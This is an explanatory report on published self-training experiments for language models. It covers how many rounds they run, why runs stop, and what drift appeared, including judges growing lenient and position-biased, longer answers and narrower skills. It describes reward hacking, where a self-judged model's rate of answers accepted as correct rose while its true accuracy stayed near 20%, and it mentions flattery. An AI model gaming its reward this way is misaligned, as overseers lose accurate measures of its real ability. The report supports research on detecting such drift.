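# Few iterations and short runs in published self-training experiments

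## What is a round of self-training, and what is drift?

Self-training improves a language model with data the model produces itself. The model writes answers, a judge scores them, and the scores determine which answers the next version learns to imitate and which it learns to avoid. Developers turned to the method because expert-written training data is expensive and scarce, and because human feedback becomes less informative as models approach the skill of the people grading them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the broader practice as a loop that runs without ongoing human correction and in which each round builds on the output of earlier ones. A loop still qualifies if a separate model does the grading, provided that nobody has to step in once it is running.

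The length of an experiment matters because each round relies on earlier output. An error in round two becomes part of the training data for round three, and researchers who stop there do not find out how it would have affected the model by round thirty.

### One round, step by step

A loop starts from a seed model, which has had no self-training yet. The example here is a general-purpose assistant trained roughly as *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes. Each round starts with a batch of prompts, which researchers take from an existing collection or have a model write. The model answers each prompt several times, say four, and the answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. A judge grades each answer from 0 to 5. If the grades are 4.3, 3, 3 and 1.7, the training program pairs the best answer with the worst and drops the other two. If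 all four tie, the prompt yields no pair. The program then uses a few thousand such pairs to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the updated model starts the next round.

Some loops train more than one model in each round. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver's answers to a question split about evenly, which suggests that the question is near the limit of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on those questions. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage that retrains the judge, so each round contains three separate trainings.

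Two update methods are most common. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the one that trains on pairs of answers, usually called DPO. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a fixed reference copy of the model, and it makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A setting called β controls how close the model must stay to the reference.

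*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The score is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

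Both methods learn from comparisons among answers, and the judge supplies their only standard for a good answer. What they learn therefore depends heavily on where the judge's verdicts come from.

### Where the reward comes from

A frozen judge keeps the same weights for the whole run, so a grade of 4 in round ten reflects the same standard as a grade of 4 in round one. The drawback, Chu and colleagues argue, is that further training carries no signal once the solver has mastered every distinction the judge can make. A frozen judge can also become less reliable as the solver's answers change, because a reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the solver near its reference model. *DeepSeekMath* addressed the same problem by retraining its reward model during the run, mixing in 10% older data.

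That makes it a co-trained judge, one whose weights change along with the model it scores. In the simplest version, the model grades its own answers, so every update to the model also updates the judge. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) compared this arrangement with a frozen judge. Either a frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or the current version wrote down what each of the model's answers lacked. Training loss fell by 0.0059 with the frozen critic and by 0.0033 with the moving one. Stranges and Yang had expected a result like this, hypothesizing that a moving judge shifts the target during training. The loss measures how well the model fitted the critic's preferences, not whether those preferences were any good.

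Researchers can also train the judge deliberately. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes loops in which a "meta-judge" compares alternative judgements and the winners become training data for the judge. To keep the judge from learning its own biases, Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. An answer assembled from solved sub-problems ranks above one written in a single attempt. These rankings are plausible on average, but the loop does not check each pair, so when a ranking is wrong the judge learns to prefer the worse answer.

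Self-training can reward agreement among the model's own answers, which requires no separate judge. Huang and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and treat the most common as correct, using it as a pseudo-label. An answer that matches it earns 1 and any other earns 0. They keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. This removes questions that are too easy or too hard, but it also leaves the vote to settle the questions on which the model is unsure. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a similar reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to an answer. Either scheme can reward a mistake that the model makes often.

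Ground truth is a standard that the loop cannot change. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model invents coding tasks and solves them, and running the code shows whether a solution works. Training cannot change what a correct program outputs. This check covers little besides correctness. The model still chooses the tasks, and most of what people ask of an assistant has no program to check it.

### How much training is "three iterations"?

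Papers usually report the length of a run in iterations, which correspond to rounds, but these counts can't be compared directly across studies because a round differs from one study to another. The table shows what one round contains in three studies. The last, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), examines models that train against judges with no reference answer, and its row describes one of several set-ups.

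| Study | Material in one round | Weight updates in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 8,000 candidate questions before filtering; batches of 128 | 5 for the challenger, 15 for the solver |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3,964 preference pairs, then 6,942 in the next round; batches of 16 | about 250, then about 430, for a single pass through the pairs |
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | 128 questions with four answers each | at most 96 |

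Even the ranking depends on the unit. The solver's fifteen steps are about a sixteenth of the updates in one pass through the 3,964 pairs, but at 128 examples per step they cover nearly half as many examples. Papers also count iterations differently. Yuan and colleagues call ordinary training on human-written examples "iteration 1", so only two of their three iterations are self-judged training. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* uses "iteration" for both its outermost loop, where the reward model changes, and its innermost loop, which repeats updates on a single batch of answers.

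Online methods make a round even harder to define. In an offline round, the model writes all its answers at the start, the judge grades them, and the model trains on that fixed set. An online method such as GRPO collects new answers at every step, so the judge's input keeps changing, and a hundred steps feed the model's altered behaviour back into its training a hundred times, even if the paper calls them all one iteration. The difference can take time to show. *DeepSeekMath* trained one version of a small model on answers from the starting model and another on answers from the current model. The two performed about equally early on, and the online version pulled clearly ahead only later, which the paper attributes to the current model's answers having moved away from the starting model's.

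Loops at the other extreme change no weights. Yang and colleagues treat these separately, as refinement at the time of use, in which a system rewrites its own prompts, stored notes or tools based on how the last attempt went. Such a system could go through hundreds of cycles without any training steps, since all of the changes are in text that the model reads.

Four measures help in comparing runs, and each leaves something out.

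- **Rounds** count how often the model's output has come back as its own training material. This is the count most relevant to compounding, but it ignores how much happens inside a round.
- **Training steps** count weight updates. The effect of one step depends on the batch size and on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.
- **Examples** count the answers or pairs used. A thousand near-duplicates count the same as a thousand varied ones.
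- **Distance from the seed model** measures the outcome instead of the effort. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: sample answers from the trained model, take the logarithm of how much more probable each is under the trained model than under the seed, and average.

Distance from the seed model comes closest to what a reader wants to know, but the KL penalty in the training objective is a poor substitute for measuring it. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current model at the start of every iteration. The penalty therefore restrains how far each round moves from the previous round's model, but no term in the objective restrains the total. The per-round KL divergences also don't add up to the divergence between the seed and the latest model, so measuring the total requires comparing those two models directly. Even a direct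 comparison measures only the size of the change, so a new writing style and a new set of values could give the same number.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change, over rounds, in what the model does or in what the judge rewards, away from what the designers intended. It doesn't include ordinary variation between one saved version and the next, or the improvement the loop is meant to produce. Because the definition depends on the designers' intent, identifying drift is partly a matter of interpretation. For example, answers that grow longer every round have drifted if the designers wanted brevity, but otherwise they may just be more thorough.

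Drift compounds when the change in one round adds to or enlarges the change in the next. This could happen in self-training because the changed model generates the next round's answers and, if the judge is trained too, a changed judge grades them.

When both the model and the judge are changing, a rising average grade is ambiguous. The answers may have improved, or the judge may have grown lenient or come to share the model's habits. Researchers can tell these apart by holding either the answers or the judge fixed. *DRACO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on long tasks, held the answers fixed to test what would be lost by using the model in training as judge instead of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Comparing two finished runs would not have isolated the difference between the judges, because each judge would have shaped the model it graded. Instead, *DRACO* took the judging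 requests from one run and sent them, word for word, to the version of the trained model saved one step earlier, so that only the judge differed. The same method would expose judge drift if researchers sent one fixed set of answers to the judge from each round. To detect drift in the model, they would send each round's answers to one fixed judge.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at the task that the reward stands for. The title of *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes a typical case. Reward hacking is one form of drift, and you cannot detect it from the reward curve alone, because the curve rises whether or not the model improves at the task. A plateau is a levelling off of performance, and a collapse is a large fall from its peak, such as the one Huang and colleagues saw when they kept their loop running. The literature also uses "model collapse" in a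 narrower sense, for the loss of variety in a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. This loss can occur without a fall in performance. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which variety shrank while the share of correct answers rose.

Accuracy and values can also change independently. A model may get worse at algebra while still behaving well, or it may stay good at algebra but acquire a political slant. The same survey cites an example of the second case, a study in which political bias intensified over successive rounds even though the experimenters had model collapse under control.

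Most studies would miss a change of that sort because they measure only accuracy or win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Huang and colleagues report accuracy on maths and general-reasoning benchmarks, while Yuan and colleagues rely mainly on win rates, with GPT-4 choosing the winner. Yuan and colleagues also checked whether their model's grades agreed with human rankings, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tracks the length and variety of the questions that a challenger writes. These extra checks catch a judge that is getting worse at grading or a challenger that is padding its questions. But a model that had become more willing to flatter its users could still pass every check if it solved the same problems and graded just as well.

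## How many rounds do published studies run, and why do they stop?

Published self-training experiments typically run for three rounds. None of the five studies compared below went past three in its main experiment, and the two that tried more took a single small model to five. The stated reasons for stopping are mostly limited computing power or shrinking gains, but some runs ended while scores were still rising, and at least one ended while they were falling.

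### The two self-judged rounds behind "three iterations"

Yuan and colleagues ran three iterations, and the model judged its own answers in only the last two. The first was ordinary training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama 2 model's win rate on this benchmark was 9.94% after the first iteration, 15.38% after the second and 20.44% after the third.

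The second self-judged round added 5.1 points, nearly as much as the 5.4 from the first. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off at some point, but their run ended before it did, so their data can't show where the limit lies or what the model would be like when it got there.

Other measurements were less encouraging. Average answer length grew from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552, and GPT-4 may simply have favoured longer answers, a possibility the paper raises. Scores also fell in both self-judged rounds on four of the five general benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. The model went from 57.5 to 54.5 to 53.1 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and from 60.3 to 59.3 to 57.7 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The paper describes performance on these benchmarks as roughly maintained, which is fair for a loss this size. That description would no longer fit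 if the same loss were repeated for ten more rounds, and two rounds are too few to tell whether the decline would have continued.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" calls its results preliminary and notes that the researchers "only ran three iterations in a single setting". It leaves open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop and leaves safety evaluation to later work. The paper suggests that safety might improve over the rounds, because a better judge could catch harder cases, but does not test this.

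### Run lengths in five studies

Later researchers varied the judge, the task and the training method much more than the number of rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the self-judging loop to mathematics. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution, compares them in pairs, and trains on the best and the worst.

In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions using a search engine. As in *R-Zero*, one copy of the model, here called the proposer, writes questions for another copy, the solver. The proposer also writes the answers, and its reward is highest when exactly one of the solver's five attempts matches its answer.

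*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used mathematics problems. It started from 2,000 easy problems with known answers and had the model label 18,000 harder ones. The loop accepts a label when two attempts agree. When they disagree, the model reviews its answers and picks one, and the loop keeps the least uncertain 30% of these cases.

HSIR, the method in *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026), checks every solution against the known correct answer. One version trains only on correct solutions, and the other uses DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. HSIR also recovers some failed solutions by cutting them off where the model had already reached the right answer, and it discards solutions that repeat themselves.

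The table counts only rounds in which a model trained on its own output.

| Study | Model size | Rounds | Material in one round | Source of the reward | What the authors measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 70B | 2 | 3,964, then 6,942 preference pairs | The model's own grades | Win rates, general benchmarks, agreement with human rankings |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B and 72B | 3 | Pairs from 400, 800, then 1,200 questions | The model's own comparisons of reasoning steps | Accuracy in maths and in judging steps |
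| Yue and colleagues | 3B and 7B | 3 | 50 training steps for the proposer, 50 for the solver | Match with the proposer's answer | Exact-match accuracy on seven question sets |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5B, 3B and 7B | 3; a side experiment at 1.5B ran 5 | 7,483, 4,078, then 2,284 newly labelled questions (1.5B) | Pseudo-labels, plus 2,000 known answers | Accuracy in maths and science |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1.5B to 8B | 3, or 1 for four of the models; a side experiment at 1.5B ran 5 | About 34,000 to 39,000 solutions, or 18,000 to 24,000 pairs | Ground truth | Accuracy and answer length, mainly in medicine and maths |

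These five studies are only a sample, so they can't show how run lengths are distributed across the field, and longer runs exist. They do show that similar round counts occur with very different judges and tasks. None of the five tested whether the model's values or its behaviour on safety questions had changed.

Experiments with the same number of rounds can differ in how much could build up from round to round. HSIR has two versions, both run for three rounds. In the version that trains only on correct solutions, each round starts again from the original base model, so an error can reach the next round only through the data. The DPO version continues from the previous round's weights, so an error can also persist in the model, which makes this version the better test of compounding.

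### Why the runs end

The clearest reason studies stop early is computing cost. Zhong and colleagues say it limited them to three rounds, and to one round for four of their seven models. Zhang and colleagues also cite limited resources, and say longer runs could help them understand the method better. Their scores were still rising at the end. The 72B model's average over six maths benchmarks was 55.9 before any self-judged training, and 59.4, 59.3 and 60.6 after the three rounds.

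Cost is a better reason to stop early with large models than with small ones. Zhang and colleagues trained each version of their model on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. Yue and colleagues needed eight for their 3B model, and each round took about four hours to train the proposer and three to train the solver. At that pace, thirty rounds of training would take roughly nine days, not counting the time to generate questions and run tests. That would be expensive for a university group, but a large company could easily afford it.

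A limited budget can also end an experiment during a temporary phase. Zhong and colleagues stopped their reinforcement-learning runs at 300 steps because the training was slow and expensive. By then, average answer length had fallen by more than a third. They note that answers often get shorter and then longer again in this kind of training, and that their models may still have been in the shortening phase. Someone who saw only those 300 steps might conclude that the method makes models concise, but a longer run could have shown the opposite.

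Shrinking gains are the other common reason for stopping. The DPO version of HSIR raised average accuracy by 8.4 points in the first round, more than three quarters of its total gain, then by 1.3 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Yue and colleagues report that their solver usually peaked after two or three rounds and that further training added little. But gains don't always shrink. Yu and colleagues' 7B model gained 1.3 points in its second round and 4.0 in its third.

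The two side experiments went just past the usual stopping point. Zhong and colleagues trained their smallest model for five rounds on medical questions. Under HSIR, its accuracy kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts, which they read as a sign of an upper limit. Under two older methods, STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy rose and then fell. All three methods filtered their training data against ground truth, so the decline can't be due to the model learning to exploit a faulty judge. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the older methods overfitted to easy examples.

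The other extension, by Yu and colleagues, shows how hard it is to recognise a peak. Their 1.5B model averaged 40.3 on five maths benchmarks in round three, 40.4 in round four and 39.5 in round five. They suggest that errors in the pseudo-labels had accumulated. The pseudo-labels certainly contained errors, since the model's accuracy on the questions still in the pool fell from 32% in round one to 14% in round three. But the individual benchmarks fit this explanation less well, because the model improved between rounds three and five from 71.2 to 74.2 on MATH and from 31.3 to 33.8 on OlympiadBench. Most of the late drop in the average came from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems on which the model solved two fewer in round five than in round four. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so those two problems outweighed the gains elsewhere, and the model may not have peaked.

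Yu and colleagues' loop also has a built-in limit, because it sets questions aside once it has labelled them. After three rounds, about 4,200 of the 18,000 unlabelled questions remained, and these were the ones the model was least certain about. Without new questions, the model would have had very little left to learn from in a run of thirty rounds.

A run could also end because the judge's grades have neared their maximum. If nearly every answer earns 5 out of 5, most prompts end in ties and yield no preference pairs. None of the five studies gives this as its reason for stopping. Yue and colleagues come closest, since they made each phase of training 50 steps long because their proposer's reward levelled off within about 50 steps.

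A model can keep changing after its reward levels off. When Yue and colleagues doubled the training to 100 steps in a single round, the 3B model's average score barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.302. But its score on PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, rose from 0.392 to 0.425, while its score on Bamboogle's multi-step questions fell from 0.216 to 0.168. Some of this may be noise, especially on Bamboogle, where scores vary a lot between repeated tests, but a flat average is still weak evidence that extra training does nothing.

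### How reporting the best round hides the rest

Many researchers who run several rounds would put the one with the best test score in their main results. That is sensible if the goal is a working model, but it leaves out the results that are most useful for understanding how the loop behaves. A loop that improves for two rounds and then gets worse for twenty would have the same reported score as one that improves for two rounds and then stays level.

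Yue and colleagues' 7B model had an average score of 0.366 after the first round, 0.372 after the second and 0.360 after the third. Their main comparison with other systems uses the second-round score for this model and the third-round score for the 3B model, so a survey that copies only the 7B figure would miss the decline. They are open about the decline and report every round separately, but they describe the last round as a plateau, although it left the model below its first-round score. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the score fell from 0.347 to 0.319. That drop is about four times the standard deviation they report for the benchmark, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A technical fault might explain it, because they describe mismatches in how the system encoded text between search steps, and these were more common in the 7B model.

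Picking the best round also inflates the reported score. Suppose a model's true performance stays flat and each round's measured score varies independently around it, following a normal distribution. The best of three scores will then be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of ten about 1.5. Longer runs would make this worse unless researchers chose the round on one set of questions and reported the score on another.

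Selection can also happen within a round. Yuan and colleagues saved their model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from another company, compare its answers on 253 prompts with those of the previous saved version. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop each round. So the model supplied its own rewards, but the stopping point depended on an outside judge. The rounds might have ended at a different point if that decision had relied on the model's own grades.

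The stopping point can even determine which model appears to benefit. Zhang and colleagues ran the original self-rewarding method on maths as a baseline. After one self-judged round, the 7B model's average had fallen from 51.9 to 50.2, while the 72B model's had risen from 57.1 to 58.7. After three rounds, the 7B model was above its starting point at 53.1, and the 72B model was below its own at 55.8. The method would therefore have appeared to help only the larger model if the study had stopped after one round, but only the smaller model after three. Neither conclusion would be safe, because six competition problems, two from a set of 30 and four from a set of 40, account for the 72B model's entire 2.7-point drop between the last two rounds. More rounds and larger tests would help separate a trend from noise.

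The best round on one test may be a bad round on another. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on GSM8K with IRPO, an older DPO-based method. Its maths accuracy barely changed over three rounds, at 91.4%, 92.0% and 91.9%. On a medical exam, the same three models scored 52.6%, 48.4% and 41.3%. A researcher going by the maths scores would choose round two or three, but medical accuracy had fallen by about 4 points by round two and 11 by round three.

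Some of that loss may be due to format, because the maths problems require free-form answers and the exam is multiple choice. It was also avoidable, since the model that Zhong and colleagues trained with HSIR stayed near 53.5% throughout. But the problem was not visible in the maths scores, and the medical scores fell faster in the third round than in the second.

### What a short run can establish

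Three rounds are often enough to answer the questions these researchers asked. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether HSIR beats other self-training methods when each gets the same budget for generating data, and HSIR had the higher average in every round. They tested seven models on five kinds of reasoning task. If they had used the same computing power for one long run, they couldn't have said whether the method works on more than one model. A few rounds may also be enough for a developer who wants a better model by next month. If most of the improvement comes in the first round and an independent test shows no more after the third, the developer should stop there and keep the best version.

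A short run is not necessarily safe just because the model has stayed close to the seed. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) studied DPO and several related methods on a fixed set of comparisons, in a simplified problem with three possible answers whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one case, the data contain many examples of a good answer and very few of a bad one. Because human preferences are partly random, the bad answer can win its comparison by luck, and training then makes that answer more likely. In the opposite case, a model that starts out as good as possible gets worse because the best answer happened to lose a rare comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in the worst instances each kind of failure has a probability of at least about 10%, and that it can occur even when the trained model stays close to the original.

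The proof covers one pass over existing data, not a loop in which the model grades itself, so it doesn't predict how often real runs go wrong. It does show that a small distance from the seed doesn't guarantee that nothing has gone wrong. Researchers still have to test the model after a single round, as all five studies did for the abilities they focused on.

These results are weak evidence about long loops. Yuan and colleagues wrote that their work opens the door to models that continually improve, but they called this a possibility. Without that caveat, it becomes a claim about dozens or hundreds of rounds based on only two rounds. People also decided when to stop in these studies, and they could use benchmarks with known answers, or a judge from outside the loop, to help them notice a bad round and go back to a better one. An autonomous system that trains itself for months would have that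 protection only if its designers built it in, and only against the kinds of decline that their tests measure.

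## What drift has already appeared within two to four rounds?

Within four rounds, researchers have seen a judge's scores shift towards full marks, answers grow longer, and solutions become less varied. In most of these cases, the main benchmark score was still rising.

### A judge that learned to give high marks

The fullest record of this drift comes from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to the self-rewarding work of Yuan and colleagues. It started from the premise that the earlier loop improved the model's answers but did little to improve its judging. The new design therefore had one model answer prompts, grade its answers, and compare its own judgements to decide which was more accurate.

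The starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which the researchers first trained briefly on human-ranked examples of judging. In each of four rounds, the model answered 5,000 prompts seven times each and graded every answer eleven times on a five-point scale. The average grades determined the preferred and rejected answers, as in ordinary self-rewarding. To train the model's judging, the program took the answer to each prompt that had the most varied grades. It then showed the model two written judgements of that answer at a time, in both orders, and had the model choose which followed the grading rules better. The judgements that did best and worst in these comparisons became a DPO training pair.

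The comparison step became badly biased after one round of training. The model preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63.04% of the time in round one and 97.68% in round two. When two judgements gave the same score, its preference for the first one rose from 47.79% to 87.75%.

A comparison that almost always favours the higher score teaches the judge to give higher scores. To isolate the change in the judge, the researchers had its successive versions grade answers from the seed model. The mean grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds, closing about two thirds of the gap to the maximum.

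Leniency doesn't necessarily harm the training, because DPO uses only the order of the grades. The judge also began giving grades such as 4.75, against its instructions, and the paper notes that these helped to separate good answers. The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.20% before self-training, then 57.73%, 66.64%, 63.35% and 62.96% over the four rounds, so it ended slightly below where it started. The test had only 190 prompts, so noise may explain some of this. The paper suggests another cause, that the model's own answers had moved away from the human-written ones in the test. In one comparison using the seed model's answers, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 kept rising, to 64.50%. However, a baseline with no judge training reached 64.44%, so the extra training explains little of the rise.

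This drift did not appear in win rates. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, the model's win rate rose from 25.47% before the loop to 27.85%, 32.66%, 35.45% and 39.44% over four rounds.

The researchers deliberately trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In rounds three and four they used only pairs of answers, and the paper reports that position bias had hindered further improvement in round three. The four-round experiment therefore includes only two rounds of the process that made the judge lenient, and can't show what ten rounds of it would have done.

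### Answers that keep getting longer

Average answer length more than doubled over Yuan and colleagues' three iterations. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* it stayed near 2,000 characters, but only because the researchers chose training pairs to limit it. They treated answers with similar grades as equally good, then used the shortest answer in the top group as the preferred one and the longest in the bottom group as the rejected one. A setting called ρ controlled the width of the groups. If the grades ran from 3 to 5 and ρ was 0.4, any answer above 4.2 counted as top and any below 3.8 as bottom.

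The researchers raised ρ from 0 in round one to 0.32 in rounds two and three and 0.4 in round four. Average length was 2,001 characters after round two and 2,064 after round three. In round four, it would have reached 2,127 with ρ at 0.3 and 2,212 with the rule off, but with ρ at 0.4 it fell to 2,003. The pressure towards longer answers therefore continued even though average length stayed nearly flat.

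Answers can grow longer even when the judge is frozen. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a frozen reward model, PairRM, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model once on 60,000 pairs of answers. The trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the training pairs and 2,198, about 35% more, when it had written them itself. The judge and the source of prompts were the same in both cases. Dividing a fixed amount of training data into more rounds improved performance but made the length problem worse.

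Shen and colleagues suspect that the drift occurs because self-generated answers are so similar. The preferred and rejected answers scored 0.86 on a measure of similarity in meaning when the model had written both, compared with 0.64 for answers from other models. Similar pairs are hard to rank, and the researchers hypothesize that forcing the model to separate them produces oversized updates and long, uninformative answers.

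The paper's remedy changes the DPO objective. Let *s* be a model's log probability for the preferred answer minus its log probability for the rejected one. Standard DPO increases the trained model's *s* minus the reference model's *s*. The new version multiplies the reference term by 1 + α, where α is a few hundredths. This favors a wider margin between the two answers when the reference model already gives the judge's preferred answer the higher probability, and a smaller margin when it doesn't. A second term discourages the model from making the preferred answers less probable. The full method gave better results than standard DPO at the same answer length. Part of the benefit may come from penalizing length, since longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, and the paper reports a moderate correlation between the new term and length.

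### Preferred and rejected answers become alike

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and had GPT-4o-mini, an outside judge, score the preferred and rejected answers. The score gap between them shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Both answers come from the current model, so as it improves and its answers become less varied, its worst attempt gets closer to its best.

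DPO's training signal weakens when the model represents the two answers in nearly the same way internally, because the upward push on one and the downward push on the other almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the pushes is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues, who think similar pairs make updates too large. The proof doesn't settle the matter, because the constant depends on the pair and could differ between rounds.

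Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 kept rising despite the fading signal, from 10.99% in the first round to 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% in the next three. The gap in the training data may therefore be an earlier sign of a plateau than the benchmark score.

The remedy uses answers from an older and a newer version of the model. For each prompt, the current model grades its own answers and some from the seed model, and the lowest-graded one becomes the rejected answer. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If one of the future model's answers earns a higher grade than the current model's best, it becomes the preferred answer, and the current model trains on the improved pairs. Two rounds of this raised the win rate to 29.44% and took as many training runs as four ordinary rounds. Using the seed model's answers without the future model gave 29.06% after four rounds, so most of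 the benefit came from the old answers.

The method keeps the two answers in each pair distinct, but the current model still grades them, so a lenient or biased judge could keep drifting. Over a long run, the seed model's answers might also become so easy to beat that the model learns little from them, and a two-round test is too short to show this.

### Higher accuracy with narrower skills

Drift also occurs when the reward comes from ground truth. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, one of the older methods whose accuracy rose and then fell in the five-round test by Zhong and colleagues. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS collection. It then trains on up to ten correct solutions per problem.

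In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with each round, but accuracy on new problems did not. In maths, Google's largest PaLM 2 model scored 41.0% after round two and 41.9% after round three. On APPS, a set of coding problems, test accuracy fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as the maths set.

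The researchers had already tried to limit drift by restarting from the original base model in every round. Continuing from the previous round's weights worked about equally well on APPS, the main test, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a programming test from outside the training set. Testing on APPS alone would have missed this difference.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked directly for downsides of this kind. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, two sets of maths problems, and programming. The first round used human-written solutions, and later rounds used the model's own answers, checked against known ones. They tried fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two.

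First-attempt accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, alternating training took Mistral 7B from 61.79% after the first round to 72.78% at its best. The researchers also sampled 50 answers to each problem and measured how much they varied in wording, meaning and, for maths, equations. Variety fell under all three methods. It fell among correct answers as well as incorrect ones, so a reduction in mistakes doesn't fully explain the decline.

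After training on GSM8K, Mistral also got worse at harder, competition-level algebra problems under both methods that included fine-tuning. DPO alone improved its overall algebra score but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems, which an average over all difficulty levels would not show.

Wu and colleagues then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed but a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mainly improved the model's choice among answers it could already produce. The evidence is weak for the common-sense questions, which have five options, because 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. It is stronger for maths. If the conclusion is right, a loop of this kind will eventually yield little further improvement unless new solutions come from another source.

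Some of these losses do not appear in every experiment. Singh and colleagues found no major decline on a broad set of difficult reasoning tasks, and their trained model beat the base model however many attempts each had. When Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model, transfer to competition maths improved over the rounds. Variety still fell, so the loss of variety is the more consistent finding.

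### Do newer judges have the same biases?

The judges in these experiments are now old, and newer ones are better in some respects. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026 as judges and found that swapping the order of two answers hardly changed their verdicts. Other irrelevant cues could still mislead them, and the same prompts also misled a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text.

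Some judges still show position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges by showing each pair of answers in both orders. The first-listed answer's share of wins differed from one half by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a model of the size that many self-training experiments use. Qwen 3 8B was also highly consistent when it repeated a judgement, so a stable judge can still be biased.

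Findings on length bias depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired answers with expanded versions of themselves. Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer version, Claude leaned towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The bias that matters most for self-reward may be a judge's preference for its own outputs. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found this preference in judges that handle images as well as text.

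All of these studies tested judges as their developers released them, but a self-training loop may change the judge. By the measure that Norman and colleagues use, the Meta-Rewarding model started with a position bias of about 6 points when comparing judgements, similar to several of the 21 judges. After one round of training, the bias had risen to 18 points, almost as bad as the worst of the 21. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a clean audit before training is weak evidence of how the judge will behave several rounds later.

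### Why researchers noticed these changes

Researchers found these drifts because the effects were large and they measured more than the reward and the main benchmark. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* is the clearest example. In its main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, then trained on its own judgments of which answers were correct. Over two rounds, the share of answers judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%.

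The study found the problem by checking answers against a key hidden from both the model and the judge. With the key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

This case also supports short runs, because two rounds were enough to reveal most of the damage. In a five-round extension, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason step by step and got most answers right, because a judge can only overrate wrong answers.

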